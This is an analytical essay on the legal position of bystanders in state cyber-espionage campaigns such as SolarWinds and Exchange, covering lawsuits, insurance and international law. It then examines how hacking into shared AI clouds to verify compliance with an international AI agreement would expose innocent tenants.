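People abroad may have another legal route when the intruder is a European state. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that British agencies' interception of foreigners' messages took place in Britain, where the agencies worked, so the foreigners could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. The two courts located surveillance in opposite places, but both choices let the claims go ahead. The European court's ruling doesn't help with claims against China, which is not a party to the convention.

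### Suing the provider

A supplier is easier to find than a foreign spy and cannot claim state immunity. But business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees, and exclude indirect losses. Suppose a customer pays $20,000 a year for a program and spends $150,000 investigating a back door in it. It could then recover at most $20,000, even if it proved that the supplier broke the contract. The New York regulator advised companies to require immediate notice of intrusions in contracts with critical suppliers. Such notice would help a customer act sooner but would not cover the cost of the investigation.

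Some bystanders could sue for negligence instead, including those with no contract, such as people whose calls to a carrier's subscribers appear in stolen records. They would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. Whether a provider took reasonable care depends heavily on the facts. SolarWinds could cite the skill of a foreign intelligence service, while Microsoft would have to answer the Cyber Safety Review Board's finding that the 2023 intrusion was preventable. Courts in common-law countries are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss.

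The best-known American case over SolarWinds relied on securities law rather than contract or negligence. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security and understated its risks to investors. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025) describes how Judge Paul Engelmayer threw out most of the case in July 2024. He ruled that the legal duty to keep proper accounting controls concerns financial transactions, not weaknesses in source code, and that the SEC was judging the company's early reports of the hack with hindsight.

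Only the claims about a security statement on SolarWinds's website survived. The SEC later acknowledged that the company had followed several of the practices the statement described. On 20 November 2025, the SEC permanently dropped the remaining claims without a penalty. It said the decision was "in the exercise of its discretion" and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

The case would have done little for Orion's customers even if the SEC had won, because securities law protects investors. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, SolarWinds wrote the disputed statement for customers, nearly a year before it had any public shareholders. The only part of the case that concerned a promise to customers was therefore about whether that promise had misled investors. Private suits remain possible,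 and Tannenbaum and Rudawski note that class actions under consumer-protection laws are common after publicised intrusions.

A bystander can also become a defendant. After the Exchange Server campaign, Simmons & Simmons' *Microsoft Exchange Server data breach* (2021) warned that regulatory action and civil claims might follow in Britain. Regardless of who broke in, a firm whose server leaked its clients' data may have to answer to those clients.

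### Insurance and one's own government

Insurance is the most practical source of money for a private company. According to Fishkin, cyber policies typically pay for forensic investigators, legal advice on whom to notify, and the notices themselves. They usually also cover restoring data and defending lawsuits. But a small bystander may spend less than its deductible and recover nothing. Many policies also exclude acts of war, and some exclude serious state-backed attacks, which can lead to a dispute over who the hackers were. When an insurer does pay, the cost passes to other policyholders through their premiums rather than to the state behind the intrusion.

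Governments can in principle claim compensation from the responsible state for their citizens' losses, but none seems to have done so publicly over any of these campaigns. Iftimie observes that sanctions and criminal charges are meant more to deter than to recover losses. A government seeking compensation would also have to argue that the intrusion broke international law, which would again raise the problem of hypocrisy that Eichensehr identified over SolarWinds.

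## The rights of third states under international law

In 2022 the *European Journal of International Law* published two articles on whether the SolarWinds campaign broke international law. Eichensehr (2022), in *Not Illegal*, argued that it probably broke no rule under current law, and that the United States had good reason to denounce and sanction Russia without calling its conduct illegal. Coco and colleagues argued that the campaign was probably illegal under most of the applicable rules.

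Whether an intrusion violated a third state's rights affects how that state may respond and whether it can claim compensation. Any state may expel another's diplomats, but only a state whose rights have been violated may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as hacking back into the intruder's systems.

No treaty deals directly with peacetime spying, so lawyers apply general rules, many of them customary. A customary rule forms when states behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires or allows it. The usual starting point is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding expert study of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. According to the manual, international law does not prohibit cyber espionage as such. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a page from a NATO-linked research centre in Tallinn, adds that most of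 the experts thought spies still had to obey every other rule, while a minority thought that espionage could make some otherwise illegal operations lawful.

Most of the debate over SolarWinds concerns the rights of the United States. A hypothetical case can illustrate the position of a third state. A shipping company in Uruguay installs the tampered Orion update. In one version, Russia's SVR disables the back door without using it, so the company's systems are exposed but not accessed. In the other, the SVR copies the company's email.

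### Territorial sovereignty

A state violates another's sovereignty if it causes damage on the other's territory or interferes with functions that only a government can perform, such as diplomacy or national defence. The Tallinn Manual experts agreed that a cyber operation causes enough damage if the owner has to repair or replace physical equipment. Some also counted the need to reinstall an operating system or essential data. Most did not count merely entering a system and copying data from it.

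Michael Schmitt, who edited the manual, reviewed each rule in Just Security's *Top Expert Backgrounder* (2020) and found no violation, because nothing had been damaged or had permanently stopped working. Schmitt thought the strongest argument for a violation was that owners had to replace infected systems before they could trust them again, but called it "quite a stretch" to base a violation on a victim's decision to do so after discovering the spies.

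Coco and colleagues make a version of that argument. They point out that CISA directed users to reinstall the affected programs, and they argue that Orion had stopped working as it should, since nobody would use a network-monitoring program without protection against data breaches.

The two sides differ partly over facts, because Schmitt was writing about a week after the back door became public, when the clean-up had barely begun. Even with more facts, they would still disagree about whether a clean-up can count as damage when the intruder broke nothing. Russell Buchan, on Völkerrechtsblog, objected that nearly every hack forces the owner to repair something. If repairs count, nearly every intrusion violates sovereignty and the damage test excludes almost nothing. Buchan would drop the test altogether. In his view, a state's right to decide who may enter its territory also covers computer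 systems located there, whether a government or a private firm owns them.

Whether Uruguay has a sovereignty claim depends on which of these views is right. Under the Tallinn majority's test, it has no claim when the SVR disables the back door, unless the cost of cleaning up counts as damage. Under Buchan's, it has a claim as soon as the SVR's code runs on a machine in Uruguay. The company's main concern is whether anyone read its mail, but copying the mail changes neither result, because the majority does not regard copying as damage and, for Buchan, the violation had already happened.

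Uruguay would have another argument if the SVR had broken into a Uruguayan ministry's systems. Coco and colleagues think that gaining remote control of systems at the US Treasury and State Department interfered with government functions, and therefore violated sovereignty even without damage. Schmitt replies that interference normally means making a function harder to perform, and that espionage alone has never been described as interference.

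Most bystanders are private organisations, which makes this second argument harder to use. A paper by Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that an attack on a single private company does not normally affect a state's sovereign functions. It gives the example of the Sands Casino in the United States, where hackers suspected of working for Iran wiped hard drives in 2014. The US government treated this as a crime and did not allege a violation of international law. If a government does not object under international law when a foreign state destroys a company's data, it will have trouble objecting when a foreign state only copies it.

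Cloud services are a further difficulty because Buchan's rule protects the state where the server is. If the Uruguayan company keeps its mail in a data centre in Brazil, the spies have entered Brazilian territory. The same applies when messages between two countries are copied from a carrier in a third. In the 2023 Exchange Online case, the group did not enter the accounts of customers who were merely exposed, so even the strictest rule would give their governments little basis for complaint.

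### Non-intervention

A state may not coerce another over matters that the other is free to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The International Court of Justice set out this test in 1986 in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Rigging another country's election is the standard cyber example.

Coco and colleagues argue that the SolarWinds hack may have met the test for coercion because it forced the US government to rearrange its priorities and spend heavily on security during a pandemic. On their reading, it is enough that the intruder could foresee this effect, even without intending it. Schmitt thinks collecting information does not compel anyone to choose anything, although a state might use the information for coercion later.

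Schmitt's narrower reading is more persuasive. Governments that discover spies nearly always change something in response, so the broader reading would turn most successful espionage into illegal intervention. The broader reading also fits third states badly, because the SVR wanted nothing from Uruguay and may hardly have noticed that a Uruguayan company had installed the update. If Russia later used stolen mail to blackmail the Uruguayan government, the blackmail could well be an illegal intervention, but that would not make the earlier copying illegal.

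### Due diligence and the no-harm principle

States also have duties regarding what others do from their territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. According to Coco and colleagues, a state breaches this duty if it knew or should have known about a harmful operation and failed to take reasonable steps within its power.

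This duty could help when hackers work for a private contractor and nobody can prove that a government gave the orders. But the victim must still show an act contrary to its rights, so Uruguay's claim would still depend on how the disagreement over sovereignty is resolved. Coco and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using treaties against unfair competition, to which both Russia and the United States belong. They rely on the claim that the campaign affected at least 18,000 institutions, but most of these were exposed rather than accessed. CCDCOE also reports that states have not agreed that the main trade agreement on intellectual property protects business secrets from foreign spies.

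Governments disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. Most NATO members think it is, while Britain and the United States think it has not yet become law, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a survey of the allies' positions at the start of 2026. Even a government complaining about malicious cyber activity may avoid invoking a legal duty. Belgium's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, for example, urged China to "adhere to these norms" and not to allow such activity from its territory.

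The duty can also apply to a state that is not involved in the operation. If hackers run an operation through routers in Norway, Norway may have to stop them once it knows about the operation and has the means to do so.

The no-harm principle better suits organisations that were burdened but not accessed. It developed largely from disputes over cross-border pollution and requires states to take reasonable steps against foreseeable, significant harm to other countries, even from lawful activities. To invoke it, Uruguay would not have to prove a violation of its sovereignty.

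One weakness is that the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted articles on the principle, confined them to physical harm. Coco and colleagues reply that it did so only to keep the project manageable. They cite treaties against interference with other countries' radio broadcasts as evidence that the principle covers more than physical harm.

The harm must also be significant. Suppose 30 organisations in Uruguay had installed the update and each spent 80 hours at $75 an hour checking its systems, as in the earlier estimate of clean-up costs:

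30 × 80 × $75 = $180,000

A loss of that size is a nuisance for the organisations but hardly a serious injury to a country. On the same assumptions, the total loss across all 18,000 customers is $108 million, but no third state can claim the whole amount. An intrusion that does a little damage in each of a hundred countries may therefore leave none of them with a strong case. The harm is greater if data was copied, though the value of that data is difficult to prove.

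### Privacy

Human rights law offers more protection to bystanders whose data the intruder took. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Russia has joined, prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy. Coco and colleagues cite a UN human rights report according to which collecting and keeping someone's communications data is an interference whether or not anyone reads it. An interference is arbitrary unless it has a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate.

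If the SVR only disabled the back door, the shipping company's employees would have little to complain about, since nobody had collected their messages. If it copied their mail, they would have a reasonable claim, arguably a better one than the SVR's intended targets, because a spy service can argue that it needs to read a foreign minister's mail but would struggle to justify reading a shipping clerk's.

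It is harder to establish whether Russia has any legal duty to an individual abroad, such as a clerk in Uruguay. Coco and colleagues argue that a state's human rights duties can extend to people abroad if it controls the infrastructure used for the hack, regulates whoever controls it, or can affect people's enjoyment of their rights from a distance. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has endorsed the third ground. The United States has long denied that the Covenant binds it outside its own territory. Eichensehr also considered human rights law but still concluded that the campaign was probably lawful.

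These rights belong to individuals rather than to their government or employer, although a government can take up its citizens' case. They can also create obligations for the bystander's own government. According to Coco and colleagues, any state with authority over the victims must make its best efforts to protect them once it knows, or should know, of the risk. A government that received a warning about Orion and did not pass it on might therefore have failed in this duty to its own people.

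### What governments have said

States make customary law, so their stated positions matter more than those of academics. The most important recent one is the common position that the African Union published in February 2024 on behalf of its 55 members. It rejects the Tallinn majority's requirement of harm. According to Patrick Terry's *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, the position treats taking data from servers in another state's territory as a violation of sovereignty, whatever the effects.

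Terry argues that the African Union is applying the ordinary rule. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, the US government called it a clear violation of sovereignty without claiming that it had damaged anything. Police who investigate in a foreign country without permission also violate its sovereignty, even if they cause no damage. On this view, anyone who wants a looser rule for cyber espionage must show that states have agreed to one.

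A spy satellite doesn't need permission from the countries below because no state has sovereignty over outer space, but a spy balloon does because it flies through a country's own airspace. If copying data from a server counts as entering the territory where the server is located, an intrusion to check compliance with an AI agreement is closer to the balloon than to the satellite.

| State or group | Date of position | Does entering a system and copying data violate sovereignty? |
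|---|---|---|
| African Union | 2024 | Yes, if the server is in the state's territory |
| France, Iran | 2019, 2020 | Yes, without any threshold of harm |
| Germany, Netherlands, Czechia, Canada | 2020–22 | Only if it has sufficient harmful effects |
| Britain | 2018, repeated in 2021 | No, because sovereignty is not a separate rule |
| United States | Several since 2012 | Probably not without harmful effects, but statements vary |
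| New Zealand | 2025 | Not in every case |
| Thailand, South Korea | 2025 | Sovereignty applies fully, with the threshold unclear |

Britain's position is the most isolated. It regards sovereignty as a general principle behind rules such as non-intervention, and thinks a state can break those rules but not the principle alone. In 2020 it had to add a reservation when NATO's doctrine on cyber operations described sovereignty as a rule. The UK Supreme Court's decision in the Bahrain spyware case is in slight tension with this view. The majority held that someone who hacks a computer in Britain from abroad acts in Britain, and so accepted the idea on which Terry's argument depends. The government can still reply that the court was interpreting a British statute, and that an act on British soil does not necessarily break international law.

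American statements are harder to reconcile. Under President Obama, State Department lawyers said that violating another state's sovereignty was unlawful. In 2020 the Defense Department's chief lawyer said that the American view was similar in some ways to Britain's. Terry now counts the United States among the states that require some harmful effect for a violation of sovereignty, while Schmitt wrote in December 2020 that it had taken no position on whether the rule existed. This vagueness is useful to the United States, which spies on a large scale and is also a frequent target.

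CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that New Zealand's updated position does not treat every unauthorised intrusion as a violation of sovereignty. It also allows states to take necessary measures, with minimal destructive effects, to defend themselves against malicious hackers. Under that position, the FBI might have been able to delete web shells from Exchange servers abroad without breaking international law.

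By July 2026, more than 100 states had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, individually or through a group, according to the *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The African Union and the EU account for 82 of them. An undated Council of Europe document put the number of states that had issued their own statements at 35. Group positions may hide disagreement among members. The EU adopted a common understanding in November 2024, but France and Germany have taken different views on whether an intrusion must cause harm to violate a state's sovereignty.

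The NATO survey found similarly mixed positions. Seventeen of the 32 allies had published national positions, and ten more were covered only by the EU's. Belgium's (2025) and Slovenia's (2026) are among the newest. Most allies regard sovereignty as a binding rule but would not apply it to operations with negligible effects. They would judge anything between negligible and substantial harm case by case.

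China submitted a position paper to the UN in July 2026 that added "digital sovereignty" to its long-standing principle of cyber sovereignty (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*, 2026). Terry infers that China and Russia take the strict view of intrusions because both objected to a clause in a cybercrime treaty that sometimes lets one state access data in another without the other state's consent. The inference is reasonable, but both countries also spy on an enormous scale, as Terry acknowledges. If China does hold the strict view, then under that view its own campaigns are illegal, and so is a foreign state's unauthorised inspection of a Chinese cloud.

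Commentators also disagree about whether widespread spying has changed the law. Skingsley describes espionage as largely accepted because everyone is thought to do it. Buchan argues that secret conduct cannot create a customary rule, because a state that denies spying is not claiming a right to spy. Mexico called American surveillance contrary to international law after Edward Snowden's disclosures.

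More states support the strict view than the lenient one in published positions, mainly because of the African Union's 55 members. But governments' reactions to actual intrusions favour the lenient view, since even the United States did not call the SolarWinds intrusion illegal. If a foreign service copies a third state's data from a server on that state's territory, the state therefore has a reasonable claim, but it could not be confident of winning.

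The African Union's position may also protect its members less than it seems to, because a foreign cloud provider may store a Kenyan company's data in Europe.

### Why neutrality does not fill the gap

The law of neutrality protects an uninvolved state's territory much more clearly, but only during an armed conflict. After SolarWinds, Senator Dick Durbin called the campaign "virtually a declaration of war". Schmitt, however, pointed out that no state or expert had ever argued that intelligence gathering alone could start an armed conflict, however severe its consequences.

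The law of neutrality could matter if two countries were already fighting and one of them broke into a data centre in an uninvolved country to destroy the other's records. But its rules suit shared networks poorly. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state does not have to stop the warring parties from using its telegraph and telephone cables. Lawyers would have to decide whether a cloud is more like a cable that only carries messages or like territory used as a military base.

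Extending neutrality to peacetime would also burden third states, because neutral states have duties as well as rights. A country with many large data centres might have to monitor them for foreign operations. Some governments would consider that more of a burden than protection against spying justifies.

### Can two states consent on behalf of everyone else?

The parties to an AI agreement could try to avoid the dispute over espionage by agreeing to tolerate each other's intrusions to verify compliance. Suppose the United States and China sign such an agreement, and China then enters an American company's cloud to check for a forbidden training run. The company has data centres in Virginia and France, and its customers include a Kenyan bank.

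A state cannot complain of an act that it validly agreed to, provided the other state stays within the limits of the agreement. American consent therefore prevents the United States from bringing a claim against China for acts within those limits, but it covers only American rights. The United States can regulate an American company, including much of what it does abroad, but it cannot permit China to enter servers on French territory. France takes the strict view of intrusions, so it would say that China had violated French sovereignty.

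The agreement would not change France's legal position. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a third state without its consent. The United States has never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law, and the principle existed before it. France would have no duty to tolerate the intrusion and could still prosecute the hackers under its own law.

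Kenya's position is weaker. If the bank's data is in Virginia, China has entered only American territory, with American permission. The bank's customers could still argue that both governments had interfered with their privacy, since the United States cannot waive other people's human rights. Kenya would have a stronger claim if its embassy in Washington used the same cloud. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives inviolable wherever they are, so the United States would break its duty to Kenya by letting Chinese inspectors read them.

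Defenders of intrusions for verification can cite the lawyers Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, who wrote in an exchange over sovereignty that "it is also widely recognized that international law does not prohibit espionage" (quoted in Schmitt and Vihul (2017), *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*). If that is right, China never needed French permission. France could forbid spying in its domestic law, but it had no right under international law not to be spied on, so the treaty did not deprive it of any. Article 34 prevents two states from imposing a new obligation on a third, and on this view the treaty imposed none.

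Both sides can accept Article 34, so their disagreement is about sovereignty. The reply also depends on an ambiguity in the claim that espionage is lawful. The claim may mean only that no rule bans spying as such, as the Tallinn experts thought, or it may mean that spies are exempt from other rules, which most of those experts rejected. On the first meaning, the defender still has to show that entering a French server without damaging it does not violate French sovereignty. Most of the Tallinn experts would agree that it does not, but France and the African Union would disagree.

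A consent clause in the agreement might even weaken the reply that spying broke no rule. The parties would not need each other's permission if that were true, so a third state could cite the clause as evidence that they believed they needed it. The parties could answer that they included the clause only to prevent retaliation, which would be a sensible reason whatever the law was.

An open agreement could also change the law over time. Buchan's objection that secret practice cannot create custom would not apply if two governments publicly claimed a right to inspect clouds. If other states accepted this claim without protest for long enough, a customary right might develop. Third states that oppose such a right therefore have reason to object early, even if the first intrusions do not harm them.

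The lenient view also covers only intrusions that do little damage. If the Chinese inspectors made a mistake in the control plane and shut down French hospitals' computers for a day, most governments would probably see at least a possible violation of French sovereignty, and American consent would be no defence against a French claim.

France could also consent, either by joining the agreement or by accepting an obligation to tolerate intrusions. Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires that acceptance to be in writing. For a cloud with data centres in many countries, the two parties would need each country's consent, and a single refusal would leave part of the cloud outside the agreement.

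## What a verifying intrusion into an AI cloud would expose

A verifying intrusion is an unauthorised entry into computer systems to learn whether somebody is keeping an agreement. It would probably affect more bystanders than ordinary espionage does. The group that read mail in Exchange Online in 2023 knew whose mail it wanted and, as far as anyone knows, left the rest alone. A state checking for forbidden AI work often would not know which of a cloud's customers was doing it, or whether any was, so it would have to look at many of them.

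This section covers intrusions into hyperscale AI clouds, which are very large commercial clouds that rent AI computing to many customers, often across several countries.

### What researchers have proposed

Several researchers include hacking among the ways to check an AI agreement, usually in a line or two of a long list. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested that intelligence agencies could use "cyber operations", along with informants and analysis of power grids, to find undisclosed data centres. They also suggested using cyber espionage to judge how capable a country's secret models are, which they thought might take one to three years to develop. They did not rely heavily on either idea, and thought states should track AI chips from the factory onwards because secret data centres are too easy to hide.

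Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) gave intelligence a larger role in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The sixth was national intelligence activities, including human, cyber and signals intelligence. Its main attraction is that it may work without the cooperation of the state being checked. They preferred national agencies to an international one, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. They cautioned that intelligence work is more adversarial than the other layers, that its effectiveness is unclear, and that third parties have trouble checking its findings. A state that broke into a cloud and discovered a violation might be unable to prove it without revealing how it got in.

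Other proposals refer to intelligence more generally. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) ranks eight ways to deal with covert projects, with whistleblowers first, intelligence gathering on known suspects second and the search for unknown ones third. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building rule-checking processors into AI chips and expect national agencies to look for attempts to get around them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes "state intelligence gathering" among the ways to locate chips.

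*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds cyber or signals intelligence in only two, by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. The count may be slightly low, since a phrase like "state intelligence gathering" could cover hacking, but hacking is clearly a minority suggestion. The paper does not estimate how well hacking would work.

These authors mostly discussed harm to the party under inspection. Baker and colleagues warned that verification could leak sensitive information, hold back innovation and centralise power, but the drawbacks they listed for intelligence work did not include effects on other tenants. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly left legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis. Scher and Thiergart came closest to discussing bystanders. They recommended keeping AI chips in separate data centres so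 that verification and enforcement would not affect other kinds of computing, and noted that cutting power to a mixed data centre would harm others who depend on it. But they were not discussing hacking, and separate data centres would not protect one AI customer from an intrusion aimed at another.

The proposals mainly concern secret facilities. A government's hidden data centre has few outside customers, so breaking into it would endanger few bystanders. Commercial clouds pose a different problem because their buildings and owners are often known but their users are not. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. If that company is a cloud provider, identifying it reveals little about who is renting the chips or what they are doing with them.

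### Where a cloud keeps the evidence

A verifier would want to know how many chips are in use, how large a training run they are carrying out, which model it will produce, and who is responsible for it. A training run is the long computation that creates a model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

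A verifier could estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and how long they worked. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice. With 1,000 chips, a run would reach the treaty's limit in

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The provider's scheduling and billing systems record how many chips each tenant used and for how long. A verifier who gets into them to measure one training run can therefore also see how much computing every other tenant is using.

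Identifying the model is harder, because the code, training data and saved copies of the model are in the tenant's own storage. A verifier with that tenant's login would expose only that tenant's data, but one with a provider's signing key might be able to open every tenant's storage.

| What the verifier wants to know | Where the provider keeps it | Whom else the access could reach | Closest earlier campaign |
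|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in use | Scheduling records | Every tenant in the region | Salt Typhoon (bulk records) |
| Size of a training run | Usage and billing records | Every tenant | Salt Typhoon (bulk records) |
| Which model | The tenant's storage | Nobody else, or every tenant if the verifier uses a provider's key | Exchange Online (stolen key) |
| Who is running it | Customer identity and payment records | Every tenant, perhaps former ones too | Salt Typhoon (bulk records) |
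| Whether the tenant is still complying next month | All of these, repeatedly | Everyone the access reaches | SolarWinds (tampered software) or Exchange Server (open back doors) |

The bulk records would show, for example, that a drug company had tripled its computing in a month or that a foreign defence ministry had started renting AI chips. As with call records, customers could not change them once they were exposed. A spy may collect such records about many people and then listen to only a few, but a verifier who does not know whom to suspect has to examine everyone's, so nearly every tenant exposed is also accessed.

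The last row follows from the length of a training run. A tenant that passes an inspection in March can start a forbidden run in April, so a single visit proves little. The verifier would have to break in repeatedly or leave a back door. A careful intelligence service might hide the back door well, as the SVR did in Orion, but every tenant's security would depend on nobody else finding it.

Copying a rule from older arms treaties might make this worse. Scher notes that nuclear agreements from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use national technical means and forbade the other to interfere with them. If an AI agreement copied that rule, and hacking counted as a national technical means, a provider that fixed the security hole the verifier was using might put its own country in breach. If the provider left the hole open to avoid this, criminals and other spies could use it too, and the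 tenants harmed could include companies in countries that never signed the agreement.

The records a treaty requires could also attract intruders. Scher and Thiergart discussed having data centres keep detailed registries of AI work, including everything needed to repeat a training run. They considered these registries highly private and thought inspectors should use them only through methods that conceal their contents, such as encryption combined with a data centre that both sides trust. An intruder who copied the records before encryption would bypass those protections. A registry covering a whole cloud would also put many companies' most valuable secrets in one place.

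### Forty innocent tenants for one violator

Suppose a hyperscale AI cloud has 2,000 tenants, and one of them is secretly training a forbidden model. A foreign agency gets into the usage records and runs a screening test that looks for patterns typical of a large training run. The test always catches the violator but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the innocent tenants:

1,999 × 0.02 ≈ 40

The agency then opens the storage of all 41 flagged tenants to see what they are training, though each has only a 1 in 41 chance of being the violator. The test clears 98 per cent of innocent tenants, but innocent tenants so outnumber violators that most of those it flags are innocent.

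The 40 tenants might include a hospital group training a model to read scans and a bank training one to detect fraud. The agency would have to look at their files to establish that they were innocent, and might see patients' scans or customers' payments. If no tenant was cheating, the agency would search all 40 without finding a violation.

In this example the agency reads the usage records of all 2,000 tenants and the files of 41. The exposure ratio depends on which data one counts:

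exposure ratio for usage records = 2,000 / 2,000 = 1

exposure ratio for stored files = 2,000 / 41 ≈ 49

The number of innocent tenants searched depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Case | Tenants screened | Innocent tenants wrongly flagged | Innocent tenants searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| Much better test | 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| Worse test | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
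| Larger cloud | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| Only the 25 largest tenants | 25 | 2% | 0.5 on average |
| Suspect already known | 0 | Not applicable | 0 |

The agency's actual error rate may be higher than 2 per cent. Scher and Thiergart examined outward signs, such as power consumption and network traffic, that might distinguish training from other uses of AI chips, and thought a determined state could disguise many of them. An agency that wanted to catch disguised runs would have to use a looser test, which would flag more innocent tenants. To make such tests more reliable, Scher and Thiergart proposed letting inspectors see the code while recording the outward signs of permitted work. An intruder would not normally have that help, so its test would probably be worse than an invited inspector's.

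Repeating the test could also add to the total. If its mistakes were independent from month to month, a monthly check would wrongly flag about 21.5 per cent of innocent tenants, or roughly 430, at least once in a year. But the same tenants would probably be flagged each time. A weather-forecasting company that looked suspicious in January would look suspicious in February for the same reason, and the agency could remember that it had already cleared the company. The yearly total might then be much closer to 40.

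The best way to protect small tenants is to leave them out of the search. If only 25 tenants rent enough chips to break the rule, the agency can ignore the other 1,975 and will probably search at most one innocent tenant. Checking a limit on large training runs therefore exposes far fewer bystanders than checking a rule that small tenants could break.

The violator can defeat this filter by breaking a large run into smaller jobs that look harmless, a tactic Scher and Thiergart warned a state might use. They said inspectors should assume that a cloud's apparently separate customers might all be working for one actor. The agency would then have to examine small tenants again and compare them with one another.

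Filtering tenants by size would also do little to help enforce a ban on AI research. Scher cites an analysis of the new techniques behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Many ordinary tenants rent that much, so an agency looking for banned research at that scale would have little reason to exclude anyone.

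### When the suspect is already known

If a whistleblower names the tenant, the agency does not have to screen anyone, which eliminates the false alarms. Other tenants may still be exposed, depending on how the agency gets in. With the suspect's own login, it may reach only the suspect's files, but through the control plane it could still open the storage of all 2,000 tenants. Only the agency's restraint would then protect them, as with Orion's customers.

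An intruding state might also avoid the cloud altogether. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that one undiscovered flaw in Slack, a workplace chat service, or in the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Hacking one engineer's phone would expose the engineer's family and friends but not the cloud's other tenants. Slack is itself a shared provider, so a flaw in it could expose thousands of unrelated organisations.

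Intrusion is therefore much easier to justify when there is a named suspect, but it is also less necessary, because the whistleblower has already identified the violator and the break-in only confirms what they said.

### Do frontier developers have clusters to themselves?

A defender of verifying intrusion could object that frontier AI is not developed on a pool of chips shared by 2,000 tenants. A frontier developer needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months and does not want other customers using them during that time. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, companies develop and run frontier AI on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips in specialised data centres. If one developer has rented an entire cluster, the verifier has only that tenant to examine and no other tenant to flag by mistake.

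This objection is probably right about the chips used in the largest training runs today, but the provider's other systems may still be shared. A dedicated server in Microsoft's cloud, for instance, still shares its network and underlying storage with other tenants. The key stolen in 2023 worked at the level of logins, so it didn't matter which machine held a victim's mail. Google's accidental outage in June 2025 spread across regions through shared control software.

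Administrative access is especially hard to separate, because the provider's staff need a way into the cluster to repair and update it. IAPS warned that thieves could take a model out of a data centre through its management network as well as its main one. It also considered weaknesses particularly urgent where several vendors and providers share responsibility for defence. An intruder could move from one cluster to another through a supplier that maintains equipment for many of them.

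A provider could build a cluster with its own logins, storage and administrators, and an intrusion into it would expose few other tenants, perhaps none. Microsoft's national clouds, which have their own signing keys, are already partly separated in this way. However, the verifier might not know how well separated a cluster was until it was inside.

An agreement would also change where violators train. Scher and Thiergart expected large runs to take place in a few big data centres if unrestricted. Once an agreement banned such runs, they expected violators to train covertly, perhaps across many sites. On the earlier assumptions, a run at the draft treaty's limit needs only 1,000 H100s for a month, far fewer than the clusters IAPS describes contain. A violator could rent that many alongside ordinary customers, so it may avoid the dedicated clusters, which are the easiest to enter without affecting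 other tenants.

Even a cluster with one tenant can contain data about many people. Scher says OpenAI and Anthropic would need close monitoring under an agreement but could continue to offer existing models to the public. Inspectors would therefore be checking for forbidden training on systems that also handle users' conversations. One of the 28 mechanisms Scher lists is monitoring what people use AI models for, in case they are doing restricted research. An intruder who did this without permission might read the conversations of millions of people and count only one tenant as accessed.

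Dedicated clusters therefore solve the false-alarm problem for a large, known developer that keeps its training separate from its public services. They help much less against a small violator or one that hides among other customers.

### Data centres in third states

IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West because of limits on energy, permits and other resources, and thinks those centres will be especially vulnerable to attack. Suppose an American developer trains a model in Brazil, and China breaks into the data centre to check whether the developer is obeying an agreement between China and the United States. The data centre is in a third state, and neither party can consent on that state's behalf. The other tenants might include Brazilian universities and government departments that chose a local data centre to keep their data in the country.

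Measures that make inspection easier could increase the number of bystanders at each site. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A university or small company above that limit would have to move its chips to such a facility or rent computing there. Scher and Thiergart also favoured concentrating chips in fewer countries, and noted that people elsewhere could still use them through the cloud.

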